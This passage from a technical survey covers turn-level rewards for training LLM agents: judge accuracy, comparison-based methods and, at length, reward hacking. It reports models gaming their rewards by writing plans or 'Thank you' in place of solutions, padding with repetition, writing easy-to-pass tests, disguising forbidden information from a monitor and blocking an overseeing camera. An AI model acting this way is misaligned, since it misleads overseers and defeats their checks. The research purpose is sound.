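Unlike GRPO's advantages, these don't average to zero within a group. A turn that scores 0 gets +0.5, and if the judge tends to give high scores, training reinforces almost everything the agent does. The formula also drops the score for the whole attempt, which MatchTIR and Dr.Credit both keep. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can fail to benefit from a judge's scores by using them badly, but it provides little evidence about how accurate the scores were.

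Tang and colleagues tested their judge's scores for finished attempts against a rule-based scorer on 410 attempts from a tool-call dataset, and the two agreed 87% of the time. The judge accepted 93% of the attempts that the scorer marked correct, but 28% of all the attempts it accepted were wrong according to the scorer. Tang and colleagues also checked 20 attempts that the scorer had rejected and found that 10 were correct. The scorer had rejected most of those 10 because it required an exact match.

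During training, this judge's prompt also contains the user's goal and the tools the task should require, because the same model wrote the task. The judge would lose this advantage on real users' requests, which don't come with a list of required tools.

### How accurately can models judge single steps?

*AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, labels each step positive, negative or neutral. A step is positive if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task, for example by narrowing down the possibilities or correcting an earlier mistake. It is negative if the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action without changing strategy. Reasonable steps that make little difference are neutral, so that agents don't lose credit for exploring.

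Ye and colleagues used these labels to test whether changes in a progress meter's estimate could separate positive steps from negative ones. They left out the neutral steps, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | Accuracy on test steps |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Direct prompting | 50.8% |
| Meter trained to predict the number of steps left | 54.7% |
| Meter trained to predict the final score | 54.9% |
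| Meter trained to predict the tokens left | 56.9% |

These are poor results for a test that left out the ambiguous steps, though a stronger judge might do much better than the one in the table. The trained meters weren't much better than guessing either, yet a similar meter still improved the agents in Ye and colleagues' main experiments. A weak signal can evidently be useful when training averages it over many turns and the final result decides the direction of each update.

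The ranking also changes with the task. The meter trained on tokens left did better overall, but it was right only 52.2% of the time on steps from GAIA, compared with 61.0% for the meter trained on final scores. GAIA is a benchmark for general-purpose assistants whose questions often require web research, and its questions were the closest in the test to research tasks. The meter trained on final scores also did better on a separate validation set.

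*ToolPRMBench* (2026) uses pairs of actions instead of labels. It takes attempts from four tool-use benchmarks and, for a single point in an attempt, gives the scorer the history so far, a correct action and an incorrect one. The scorer has to prefer the correct action. This works when a booking tool needs a particular flight number, but it can't represent the choice between searching for a study of London and one of Stockholm, where both searches are reasonable and the better one depends on what they find.

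### Checking a turn and predicting its value

A judge can score some turns from the transcript alone. For example, it can check the agent's summary of a table against the table itself, or detect that a search repeats an earlier one. A good model can often do this well, and open-ended tasks include many turns that can be scored this way.

Whether a search was worth running depends on what happens afterward. When the agent decides to look for roadside measurements, the value of that decision depends on whether a suitable study exists, whether the agent opens it and reads it correctly, and whether the finding improves the report. AgentPRM defines promise this way, as an average over everything the agent might do next. On a closed task, the judge can often work out the next steps because only a few are sensible. On a research task there may be hundreds of sensible next steps, and the judge has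 no record of how similar choices turned out.

The value of a turn also depends on which agent took it. Suppose a report based on the monitoring study is acceptable 90% of the time if the agent reads the study's tables correctly, and never if it misreads them. Opening the study then gives a 45% chance of success to an agent that reads tables correctly half the time, and an 86% chance to one that reads them correctly 95% of the time. If a plainly written government summary gives either agent a 60% chance, the weaker agent should open the summary and the stronger one the study. A judge that considers only source quality would recommend the study to both.

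AgentPRM can learn this difference because it is trained on the agent's own attempts, but its estimates go out of date as the agent improves. DeltaTTG pools runs by many models, so one meter works for several agents, but its estimates describe a typical agent rather than the one being trained.

A developer can reduce the forecasting by having the judge score turns after the attempt ends. The judge then has the search results, but it must estimate how much the search contributed, and a bad report may lead it to score a good search too low. Dr.Credit avoids that problem by asking its judge only whether a page adds support for a written criterion.

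Training a model to make the forecasts is possible in principle, but none of the trained models described here used research reports as training data. Such a model would need final scores for many thousands of attempts, and at that scale the scores would almost certainly come from an LLM judge. The model would then learn to predict which turns lead to reports that the judge scores highly.

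## Can comparisons between attempts replace scores?

An LLM judge that gives a congestion report 0.84 may give the same report 0.87 on a second reading. This difference matters little when the reports vary widely, but the reports become more alike as the agent improves. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge score one group of attempts repeatedly during training. The scores for a single attempt varied about as much as the scores for different attempts.

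GRPO magnifies this noise because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four reports that score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as if they had scored 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If the judge scored the reports again, it could easily reverse the order of the first and last.

A judge can instead read two reports together and pick the better one. If it is more lenient than usual, it is lenient to both. It can also more easily notice that only one report accounts for the city's new buses.

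### Turning wins into scores

The usual way to get scores from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each report a hidden score $r$ and assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If report A wins 75% of its comparisons with report B, A's score is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 higher than B's. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A's score is 2.20 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these predictions.

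The model can't represent circular preferences. A judge might prefer A to B for its sources, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its coverage, and no set of scores would fit all three choices.

### ArenaRL: a tournament of attempts

ArenaRL ranks the attempts in a group and trains on the ranks. An LLM judge compares the reasoning, tool calls and final answers of two attempts using a rubric, then repeats this with the attempts in the opposite order, because LLM judges tend to favour an attempt based on its position. A group of eight has 28 pairs to compare, and a group of 16 has 120.

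To reduce the number of comparisons, ArenaRL runs a knockout tournament. The agent makes one attempt by always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares every other attempt with that one. ArenaRL uses the results to seed the tournament so that the strongest attempts don't meet in the first round. Zhang and colleagues tested several tournament formats on travel-planning tasks with groups of eight attempts. They measured how often two LLM judges preferred the trained agent's work to a strong proprietary model's.

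| How ArenaRL ranked the attempts | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each attempt against one fixed attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons. In a group of $N$, an attempt that finishes in place $k$, counting from 0, gets a reward of $1 - k/(N-1)$. ArenaRL then normalises these rewards as GRPO does, so in a group of eight the winner always gets +1.53 and the last attempt −1.53, even if all eight are equally good. Ranking helps only to the extent that the judge compares attempts more consistently than it scores them.

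The main experiments used 8-billion-parameter agents that had first learned to copy recorded trajectories. The writing column averages three public benchmarks.

| Training | Travel, win rate | Research, win rate | Research tasks with a valid answer | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying trajectories only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with judge scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO with judge scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
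| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

Comparison may not be the only cause of these very large differences. ArenaRL's judge received the whole attempt, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO received only the final answer. The research win rates count only valid answers, and the GRPO agent gave just 17 on 100 tasks, mostly because it filled its context window. GRPO made this problem worse, which noisy scores alone probably don't explain, since any judge should give a missing answer a low score. ArenaRL's 6.7-point gain over GRPO on the writing tasks is easier to interpret because those tasks needed no tools.

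The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two judges in the travel and research tests. The LLM judgements agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, which makes it less likely that the agent had merely learned Qwen3-Max's preferences.

ArenaRL can also work without recorded trajectories, at least on one simple task. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B directly to find nearby places for travellers, its win rate rose from 0 to a peak of 71%. The agent that first copied trajectories reached 66.1% on the same task, though it started from a less developed version of the model.

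However, all turns in an attempt still share one advantage, as they do in GRPO.

### Comparing conversations instead of replies

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue against the obvious remedy of comparing individual turns. A direct answer to a user's question usually looks better than a request for more details, but if the chatbot lacks information, the request may lead to a much better answer later. A rater who sees only the two replies can't tell whether this is such a case.

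"Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback" compared two ways of training a simulated teacher to explain a topic to a student with particular learning habits. One agent learned from comparisons of whole conversations and the other from comparisons of single replies, both with the same kind of Bradley–Terry reward model. Gemini Ultra preferred the first agent's conversations 55% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 82% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter one. With a smaller judge, whole-conversation training also won 59% of the time against a version that continued the conversation from each reply before comparing the results. Language models, not people, supplied all these preferences.

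Lang and colleagues' own method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), doesn't use Bradley–Terry scores. The agent produces two conversations, a preference model estimates which is better, and a critic estimates how much each turn changed the chance of winning. In theory, training converges on a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after allowing for a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a policy exists even when preferences are circular. With the larger model, Gemini Ultra preferred a variant of MTPO to whole-conversation training with Bradley–Terry scores 86% of the time. This advantage may have come from comparing new conversations throughout training rather than from handling circular preferences, because the Bradley–Terry reward model learned from old conversations and stayed fixed.

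In a second task, the agent sold cars and tried to get a high price. An agent trained directly on prices averaged 58.4, and one trained with MTPO averaged 58.6 using only a model that predicts which of two sales is better. So here, comparisons worked about as well as numerical rewards. But MTPO still needs a critic to divide the result among the turns.

### Getting turn-level rewards from a preference

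There is also a way to derive turn-level rewards from the probabilities that a language model gives to its own turns. Suppose training maximises the reward $R(\tau)$ for an attempt $\tau$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. If the model could choose freely among whole attempts, the best policy for a task $x$ would be

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

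where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy makes an attempt more probable than before if its reward is high. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$R(\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is unknown, but it is the same for every attempt at a task, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one attempt's reward from another's. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this cancellation to train a model $\pi_\phi$ to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, without calculating $R$.

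The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its turns. The tools' responses don't depend on which model is in use, so they cancel as well. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each turn $a_t$, given the history $h_t$ before it, contributes

$$r_t = \beta\left[\log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

This is the implicit reward. If the search for roadside measurements has a log-probability of −10 under the trained model and −12 under the starting model, and $\beta$ is 0.05, its reward is 0.05 × (−10 + 12) = 0.1. The search is about 7.4 times as probable under the trained model as under the starting model. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the reward would be −0.1.

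No one has to label a turn, but the comparisons test only the totals. Here are two ways of dividing the same total in an attempt that beat another:

| Turn | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the study | +0.10 | 0 |
| Repeats the search | 0 | +0.10 |
| Writes the report | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the losing attempt totals −0.10, both divisions give the winner a 57% chance of being preferred, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer either division. Comparing two attempts that make the same search after the same history can help, because the search adds the same amount to both totals and the preference must come from what they did afterwards. But if better attempts also tend to begin with a long plan, the plan may get credit whether or not it helped.

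The derivation also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences, that training has found the best possible $\pi_\phi$, and that tools respond predictably. A search engine that returns the study only some of the time breaks the last assumption, because the agent can't choose which results come back.

### iStar: learning the rewards during training

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses this formula in a method called iStar. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and a scorer sorts them into good and bad. A second model, which usually starts as a copy of the agent's model, learns from pairs of good and bad attempts. The ratio between its probabilities and the agent's gives a reward for each turn. iStar normalises these rewards across the eight attempts, adds them to the usual advantage for the whole attempt,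 updates the agent and repeats.

The ratio uses the agent's most recent snapshot, not the frozen starting model. A turn therefore gets a high reward when the second model assigns it a higher probability than the current agent does, and the reward shrinks as the agent's probability approaches the second model's.

An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), included a theorem that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but the conference version omits it. The equation behind the theorem covers only the sum of an attempt's rewards, so it doesn't support the paper's further claim that each reward is a roughly unbiased estimate of that turn's contribution.

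iStar did well on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a version of Sokoban that the agent sees as images. These are average success rates over three training runs of 7-billion-parameter models:

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the variation between runs, but its lead on VisualSokoban is clearer. In single-run ablations on WebShop, RLOO alone reached 76.6% and iStar 89.1%. Adding the turn rewards to the final reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, and rewarding individual tokens instead of turns gave 82.0%. Changing the weight on the turn-level advantage from the published value of 1 lowered the result just as much, to 79.7% at 0.5 and 78.1% at 2, close to RLOO alone.

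The most relevant test for open-ended work is SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations in which each speaker has a private goal. GPT-4o scored the agent from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal.

| Agent and conversation partner | GRPO, hard cases | With iStar | GRPO, all cases | With iStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, with itself | 6.97 | 7.11 | 8.31 | 8.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o | 6.42 | 6.76 | 7.84 | 8.36 |
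| Llama3.1-8B, with itself | 7.92 | 8.06 | 9.12 | 9.20 |
| Llama3.1-8B, with GPT-4o | 6.68 | 7.16 | 8.14 | 8.45 |

iStar improved every figure, and the gains were larger with the unfamiliar partner. They are much smaller than the paper's wording suggests, however. Liu and colleagues report improvements of 14% and 48% for Llama on the hard cases, but these are differences of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7% of GRPO's scores.

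The ablations didn't include conversations, so it is unknown which parts of iStar produced these gains. In one comparison, though, preferences alone were not enough. Llama trained directly with DPO on preferences between its own new conversations scored 6.68 on the hard cases with itself as partner, well below GRPO's 7.92.

iStar's preferences also depend on scores. In SOTOPIA, a conversation counts as good if an LLM judge gives it more than 6, and the usual advantage uses the judge's score as well. Two conversations that score 7 and 9 are both good, so iStar never learns which was better. A developer could replace the threshold with direct comparisons like ArenaRL's, but these experiments didn't try that.

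### Progress Advantage: using models that already exist

Many developers publish both a trained model and an earlier version of it. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same ratio from such pairs, with no further training, and calls the result Progress Advantage.

They also deal with unpredictable tools. When results depend on chance, the ratio no longer equals the reward for a turn, but it does equal the advantage of the action under the best policy:

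$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*$ is the expected result before the agent acts and $Q^*$ is the expected result once it has chosen an action, both including the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding the monitoring study, and the chance of a good report is 90% with the study and 30% without it. If we ignore the penalty, $Q^*$ for the search is 0.6. If $V^*$ was 0.5, the advantage is +0.1 whatever the search returns. Comparing the chances of a good report before and after the search would give +0.4 if it found the study and −0.2 if it didn't.

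The equation holds only if training has reached the best policy for its reward. Oh et al. acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check this for published models. The reward is also the one the original developer used, which may have had little to do with good research reports.

Oh and colleagues first used the ratio to choose one of eight attempts at each task. The table shows average success rates over four benchmarks, covering tool calls, online shopping, office and travel tasks, and airline customer service:

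| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a process reward model trained on mathematics | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress Advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| A perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Progress Advantage achieved about half of the possible improvement over a random choice. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining the token values for each task, which probably inflates these results. However, they report that using one fixed method for all tasks still beat the other scorers.

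The ratio can also be used to monitor an agent by predicting whether an attempt succeeded. The measure is the probability that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On airline tasks, Progress Advantage reached 0.72 to 0.87 across four agents, compared with 0.52 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. On retail tasks, the judge did better for three of the four agents, with 0.90 against 0.68 for one of them. A third test used the turn with the lowest ratio to guess where a failed attempt went wrong. On one of the test's two parts, this method did nearly as well as a model trained for that purpose.

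How well the ratio works depends on the choice of earlier model. Oh and colleagues trained an agent on Sokoban and used the ratio to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. When the earlier model was the one the agent was trained from, the ratio picked a successful attempt every time. With an older model from the same family, it beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, where the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction, every version fell far short of a perfect choice.

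None of these experiments used Progress Advantage as a reward for training an agent.

### What users' replies and corrections can add

Users compare an agent's work with what they wanted, and their replies can supply information that a judge lacks. In Lang and colleagues' chatbot example, the user's response to a request for details helps show whether the request was worthwhile. If a user answers the congestion report with "that study measured background pollution, not roadside pollution", the correction identifies the turn in which the agent misread the study.

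A correction can also produce a preference. If the agent rewrites the report and the user accepts the new version, the developer has two versions and knows which is better. The pair can teach the agent to describe the study correctly. But when both versions rest on the same research, the pair contains no information about which searches were useful, because earlier turns cancel in any comparison of attempts that share them.

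Users rarely see those searches, so they are unlikely to notice that the agent missed an important study. Silence is also hard to interpret, because both satisfied users and users who have given up may leave without replying. Someone who asks for a report on congestion charges often doesn't know enough to spot a wrong conclusion.

Oh and colleagues' selection experiment included WildReward-8B, a reward model trained on many conversations between users and chatbots. The attempts it chose succeeded 33.1% of the time with Gemma4-4B and 54.8% with Qwen3.5-9B, almost exactly the rates from choosing at random. This is weak evidence against user feedback in general, because the model was trained on ordinary chats but tested on agents with tools. A model trained on users' responses to agents' work might do better.

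## How do agents game turn-level rewards, and what guards against it?

Known answers, rubrics, judges and preferences all measure a turn's value imperfectly. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common whatever the reason for the score, so if a useless action scores well, the agent learns to repeat it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require an intention to cheat.

Turn-level rewards give an agent more chances to benefit from a judge's mistakes than an outcome reward does. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a high score to 1% of the things it reads. If it reads only finished reports, it errs in 1% of attempts. If it scores each of 60 turns and its errors are independent, it errs at least once in 45% of attempts. In practice, a judge's errors usually follow a pattern, such as a preference for pages full of statistics, and training teaches the agent to exploit it.

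Single turns are also harder to check than results. Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment and found that 32 proposed methods for cases where a step's correctness is either unavailable or measured by a proxy.

### Ten poor turns or three good ones

Suppose one agent researches the congestion report in three turns that score 0.5 each, and another takes ten turns that score 0.2 each. If training adds up the scores, the second agent wins by 2.0 to 1.5, although every one of its turns was worse. An outcome reward corrects this only if it scores the first agent's report more than 0.5 higher. Other ways of combining the scores give different results:

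| How training combines the scores | Ten turns at 0.2 | Three turns at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sum, with each later turn multiplied by a further 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| Sum, with each later turn multiplied by a further 0.9 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Worst turn | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Discounting later turns reduces the reward for padding, but it also reduces the credit for a search whose benefit comes late. Averaging rewards across turns removes the reward for padding, but an agent can then raise its score by skipping a necessary turn that scores below its average.

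Normalisation can also help, depending on what the algorithm normalises. If GRPO normalises only the totals of these two attempts, the padded attempt gets +1 and the better one gets −1. If it normalises the individual turn scores, as the step-by-step version in *DeepSeekMath* does, it first subtracts their average of 0.27. Each turn that scored 0.2 then becomes negative, so every extra one lowers the agent's total. TRACE's one-step credits also avoid the problem, because they telescope to a total that doesn't depend on the number of turns.

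### When the sum rewards giving up

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking with a process reward model for mathematics. They trained the reward model on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, and it found errors on ProcessBench slightly better than the best previous model. They then used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

When training added up the step scores, performance collapsed after 25 training steps. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

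One of their training examples shows how this happens. The model wrote three steps of planning and six steps of solution, and got the answer wrong. These are the scores for the nine steps:

| Part of the response | Step scores | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.71 |
| Solution | 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 | 2.54 |

The reward model correctly gave negative scores to the incorrect steps. But the model being trained would have earned more by stopping after the plan, and it learned to write plans without solving the problem. So besides padding, an agent can gain by leaving out hard steps when they risk negative scores and easy steps earn high ones.

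### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, scores an attempt by its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an attempt of $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The worst step and everything that led to it share its score, while later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version, which multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as before:

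$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

At $T = 0.1$, the setting used in training, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 give a total of about 0.10. In the nine-step example, even a much higher $T$, which spreads the weight more evenly, made all nine advantages negative, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

These are the averages over the five benchmarks, using the best saved version of each model:

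| Training reward | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers | 48.3% |
| Process rewards, worst step | 49.3% |
| Process rewards, worst step, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Process rewards also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. Nearly all of the lead of 53.3% over 48.3% comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, so it is less impressive than it looks. But the combination also did best with two other models, beating rewards for correct answers alone by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

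PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With process rewards alone, the hacking began at step 270, when the process rewards rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening before the lack of a solution can affect the score. Gadetsky and colleagues' supervised reward model also rewarded empty answers, while their unsupervised one was somewhat more robust.

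Another version failed because its baseline subtracted an average amount for every step. A response with more steps therefore scored lower than one with fewer steps and the same total reward, and the model learned to put its whole response into a single step. Agents could similarly pack many tool calls into one turn.

PURE's rule is also less suitable for research than for mathematics. A wrong step in algebra usually ruins the solution, but a failed search only uses up a turn. Because the rule values an attempt by its worst step, one failed search scored at 0.1 would give the whole attempt a value of 0.1, even if its other turns scored 0.9 and 0.8. An extra turn can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the agent would learn to run a few safe searches and write its report early. Cheng and colleagues tested the rule only on mathematics.

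### A shopping agent that scored higher and succeeded less

In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found reward hacking in a multi-turn agent. They trained a reward model to rate each turn between −1 and 1, so that the ratings in an attempt would add up to its final score. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter WebShop agent with GRPO, using only the total rating as the reward. The total rose steadily throughout training, but the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell.

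The problem here came from the reward model rather than the method of dividing credit, since GRPO gave every turn in an attempt the same advantage. WebShop's real score can't exceed 1, but the reward model's predicted scores for ten turns can add up to much more, and training rewards the agent for finding actions that raise that total.

### Flaws in judges and rubrics

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges comparing answers with a reference often accepted responses that contained no answer. A colon or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" could be enough. The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to write only such openings.

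Rubrics narrow what a judge has to decide, but an agent can still meet a criterion without achieving its purpose. In Shao and colleagues' example, an agent copies source text to improve its citation score. Similarly, if a criterion requires measured pollution levels, a careless judge will accept any figure, even one from the wrong city.

A turn-level judge also reads web pages written by strangers. It may give a higher score to a turn that opens a press release calling itself "the definitive measurement of the charge's effect" than to one that opens a cautious study. If so, the agent will learn to open press releases. It can raise its score this way without writing anything misleading itself.

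### Keeping the real outcome in charge

Developers can add an outcome reward to the turn rewards, as MatchTIR and Dr.Credit do. PURE found that using correct answers to reward outcomes on a tenth of the problems prevented reward hacking when training used the lowest step reward, but not when it used the sum of the step rewards.

Even a correct-answer check can fail if the process rewards are too strong. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 365. It had started to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, so the checker accepted them. The collapse came only five updates after the first of these responses. Scoring repetitive responses 0 didn't help much, because the model shifted to forms of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

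RSPO separates the two rewards completely. It repeats the following cycle:

1. A copy of the agent trains for three updates on the turn rewards.
2. The copy attempts some tasks, and RSPO stores these attempts with their real final scores in place of the turn rewards.
3. The agent itself trains for three updates on final scores only. Seven-eighths of the data comes from its own attempts and one-eighth from the stored ones, with the highest-scoring attempts first.

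Turn rewards therefore influence what the agent gets to learn from, but the final score decides whether an attempt was good. These are average success rates over three training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Algorithm | ALFWorld | With RSPO | WebShop | With RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |

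With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains averaged 2.4 points on ALFWorld and 4.0 on WebShop. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model benefits less from the copy's attempts because it already tries a wider range of approaches.

RSPO also uses more computing power, because the copy needs as many updates as the agent. A control trained the copy on final scores instead of turn rewards, with everything else unchanged. This version reached 64.1% on WebShop, compared with 70.6% for RSPO and 65.1% for plain GRPO. The extra updates alone therefore probably don't explain the gain, although results varied by four or five points between runs. Late in training, the RSPO agent returned to the same states about half as often as the GRPO agent, which is consistent with turn rewards widening the search.

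### Paying once, and changing the scorer

A reward for new progress gives the agent less reason to repeat itself. Dr.Credit's support histories work this way, and *TSPO* (2026) applies a related idea to questions with known answers by tying turn rewards to the first appearance of the answer. Removing the histories eliminated most of Dr.Credit's benefit, but that experiment measured report quality, so it is only indirect evidence about gaming. The judge still has to detect when two pages make the same point, and an agent could learn to find pages that repeat an old fact in unfamiliar words.

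Developers can also update the scorer during training, so that the agent doesn't have thousands of attempts to exploit the same flaw. Shao and colleagues add criteria against bad habits as they appear. Liu and colleagues describe PRIME, which keeps retraining its reward model as the agent improves. Cheng and colleagues recommend alternating between training the reward model and the main model, but leave this to future work.

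Updating the scorer requires new information, and Cheng and colleagues point out that methods like PRIME still rely heavily on known answers. If the new labels come from the same judge as before, the updated scorer will inherit the judge's mistakes. Prompting the judge to look for suspicious behaviour may catch crude tricks, such as an empty report, but probably not a bias that is part of the judge's own standard of quality.

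### When a model also judges the outcome

Researchers could see the reward hacking in the mathematics and shopping experiments because a program measured real success alongside the training reward. The congestion report has no such measurement. If an LLM judge's scores rise during training, the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the reports are getting better or the agent is learning what the judge scores highly. RSPO can replace turn rewards with a final score, but if a model produces both, the final score may contain the same errors.

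A developer can keep a second judge out of training and use it only for monitoring. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's scores level off, the developer can stop training. Dr.Credit still outscored GRPO under other judges, but judges from different companies may all give higher scores to long, confident reports, in which case their scores will rise together.

Human experts can provide a more independent check. Suppose they compare 50 reports by the current agent with 50 by an earlier version and prefer the new reports half the time. The 95% interval for their preference rate runs from about 36% to 64%, so a sample of this size detects only large changes, such as an agent starting to write nonsense. It could easily miss an agent becoming slightly less accurate and more persuasive.

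PURE's result suggests using expert scores in training for a tenth of the tasks. Cheng and colleagues chose the problems with known answers at random from the same collection as the others, so the model couldn't tell which problems had them. Mixing trivia questions into research tasks wouldn't offer the same protection, because an agent can easily tell a trivia question from a request for a report. It could learn to answer the trivia questions honestly and still write reports that exploit the judge.

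The equivalent for research reports would be to send a random tenth of them to experts. Dr.Credit's training set has 7,149 queries with eight attempts each, so experts would read about 5,700 reports in one pass through it. At an hour per report, one person would need roughly three years of full-time work.

Programs can easily check that a cited page exists, that the agent opened it, and that a quoted figure appears on it. These checks keep agents from gaining reward by inventing evidence, but they don't detect when a real figure comes from a badly designed study.

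### Rewarding steps that people can approve

So far, the outcome has protected against faulty turn scores. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argue that outcomes are the greater danger. They distinguish systems built from steps that people can understand and supervise from systems that developers optimise end to end for a final result. They expect the first kind to be more useful for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and other work whose results take years to appear or are hard to measure. They also expect it to be safer as systems become more capable, because a system optimised for a measured result may raise the measurement in ways its developers don't understand.

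Suppose the judge of the congestion report prefers confident conclusions. An agent that opens only studies that favour the charge can write a more confident report, and an outcome reward will reinforce the one-sided searches that made it possible. Each search looks reasonable on its own, so the problem appears only in the plan as a whole.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) address this in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA removes this link and adds an overseer, who scores how promising an action looks before its consequences are known:

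$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \ge k} \gamma^{\,j-k} R_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } R_k + P_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the immediate reward for turn $k$ and $P_k$ is the overseer's approval. The optimisation ignores rewards from later turns, but the overseer can consider where an action is likely to lead when deciding whether to approve it. In the example, favourable searches gain nothing from the confident report they make possible. They earn credit only if the overseer thinks they are a good way to research the question.

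MONA also changes the incentive to pad, because later turns don't count towards the current turn's reward, so an agent gains nothing by prolonging an attempt. It has reason to run another search only if the overseer approves of that more than of starting to write.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, with a reward if the code passed its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the second step's reward had no effect on the tests, and the model didn't learn this trick.
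- A model processed loan applications in two steps, with a reward that favoured decisions based on nationality and a monitor that penalised open use of it. Ordinary training led the model to pass the information to the second step in disguised form, and MONA avoided this.
- In a small grid world, an agent pushed boxes into a hole under the view of a camera that was supposed to end the task after one box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while the MONA agent did the intended task.

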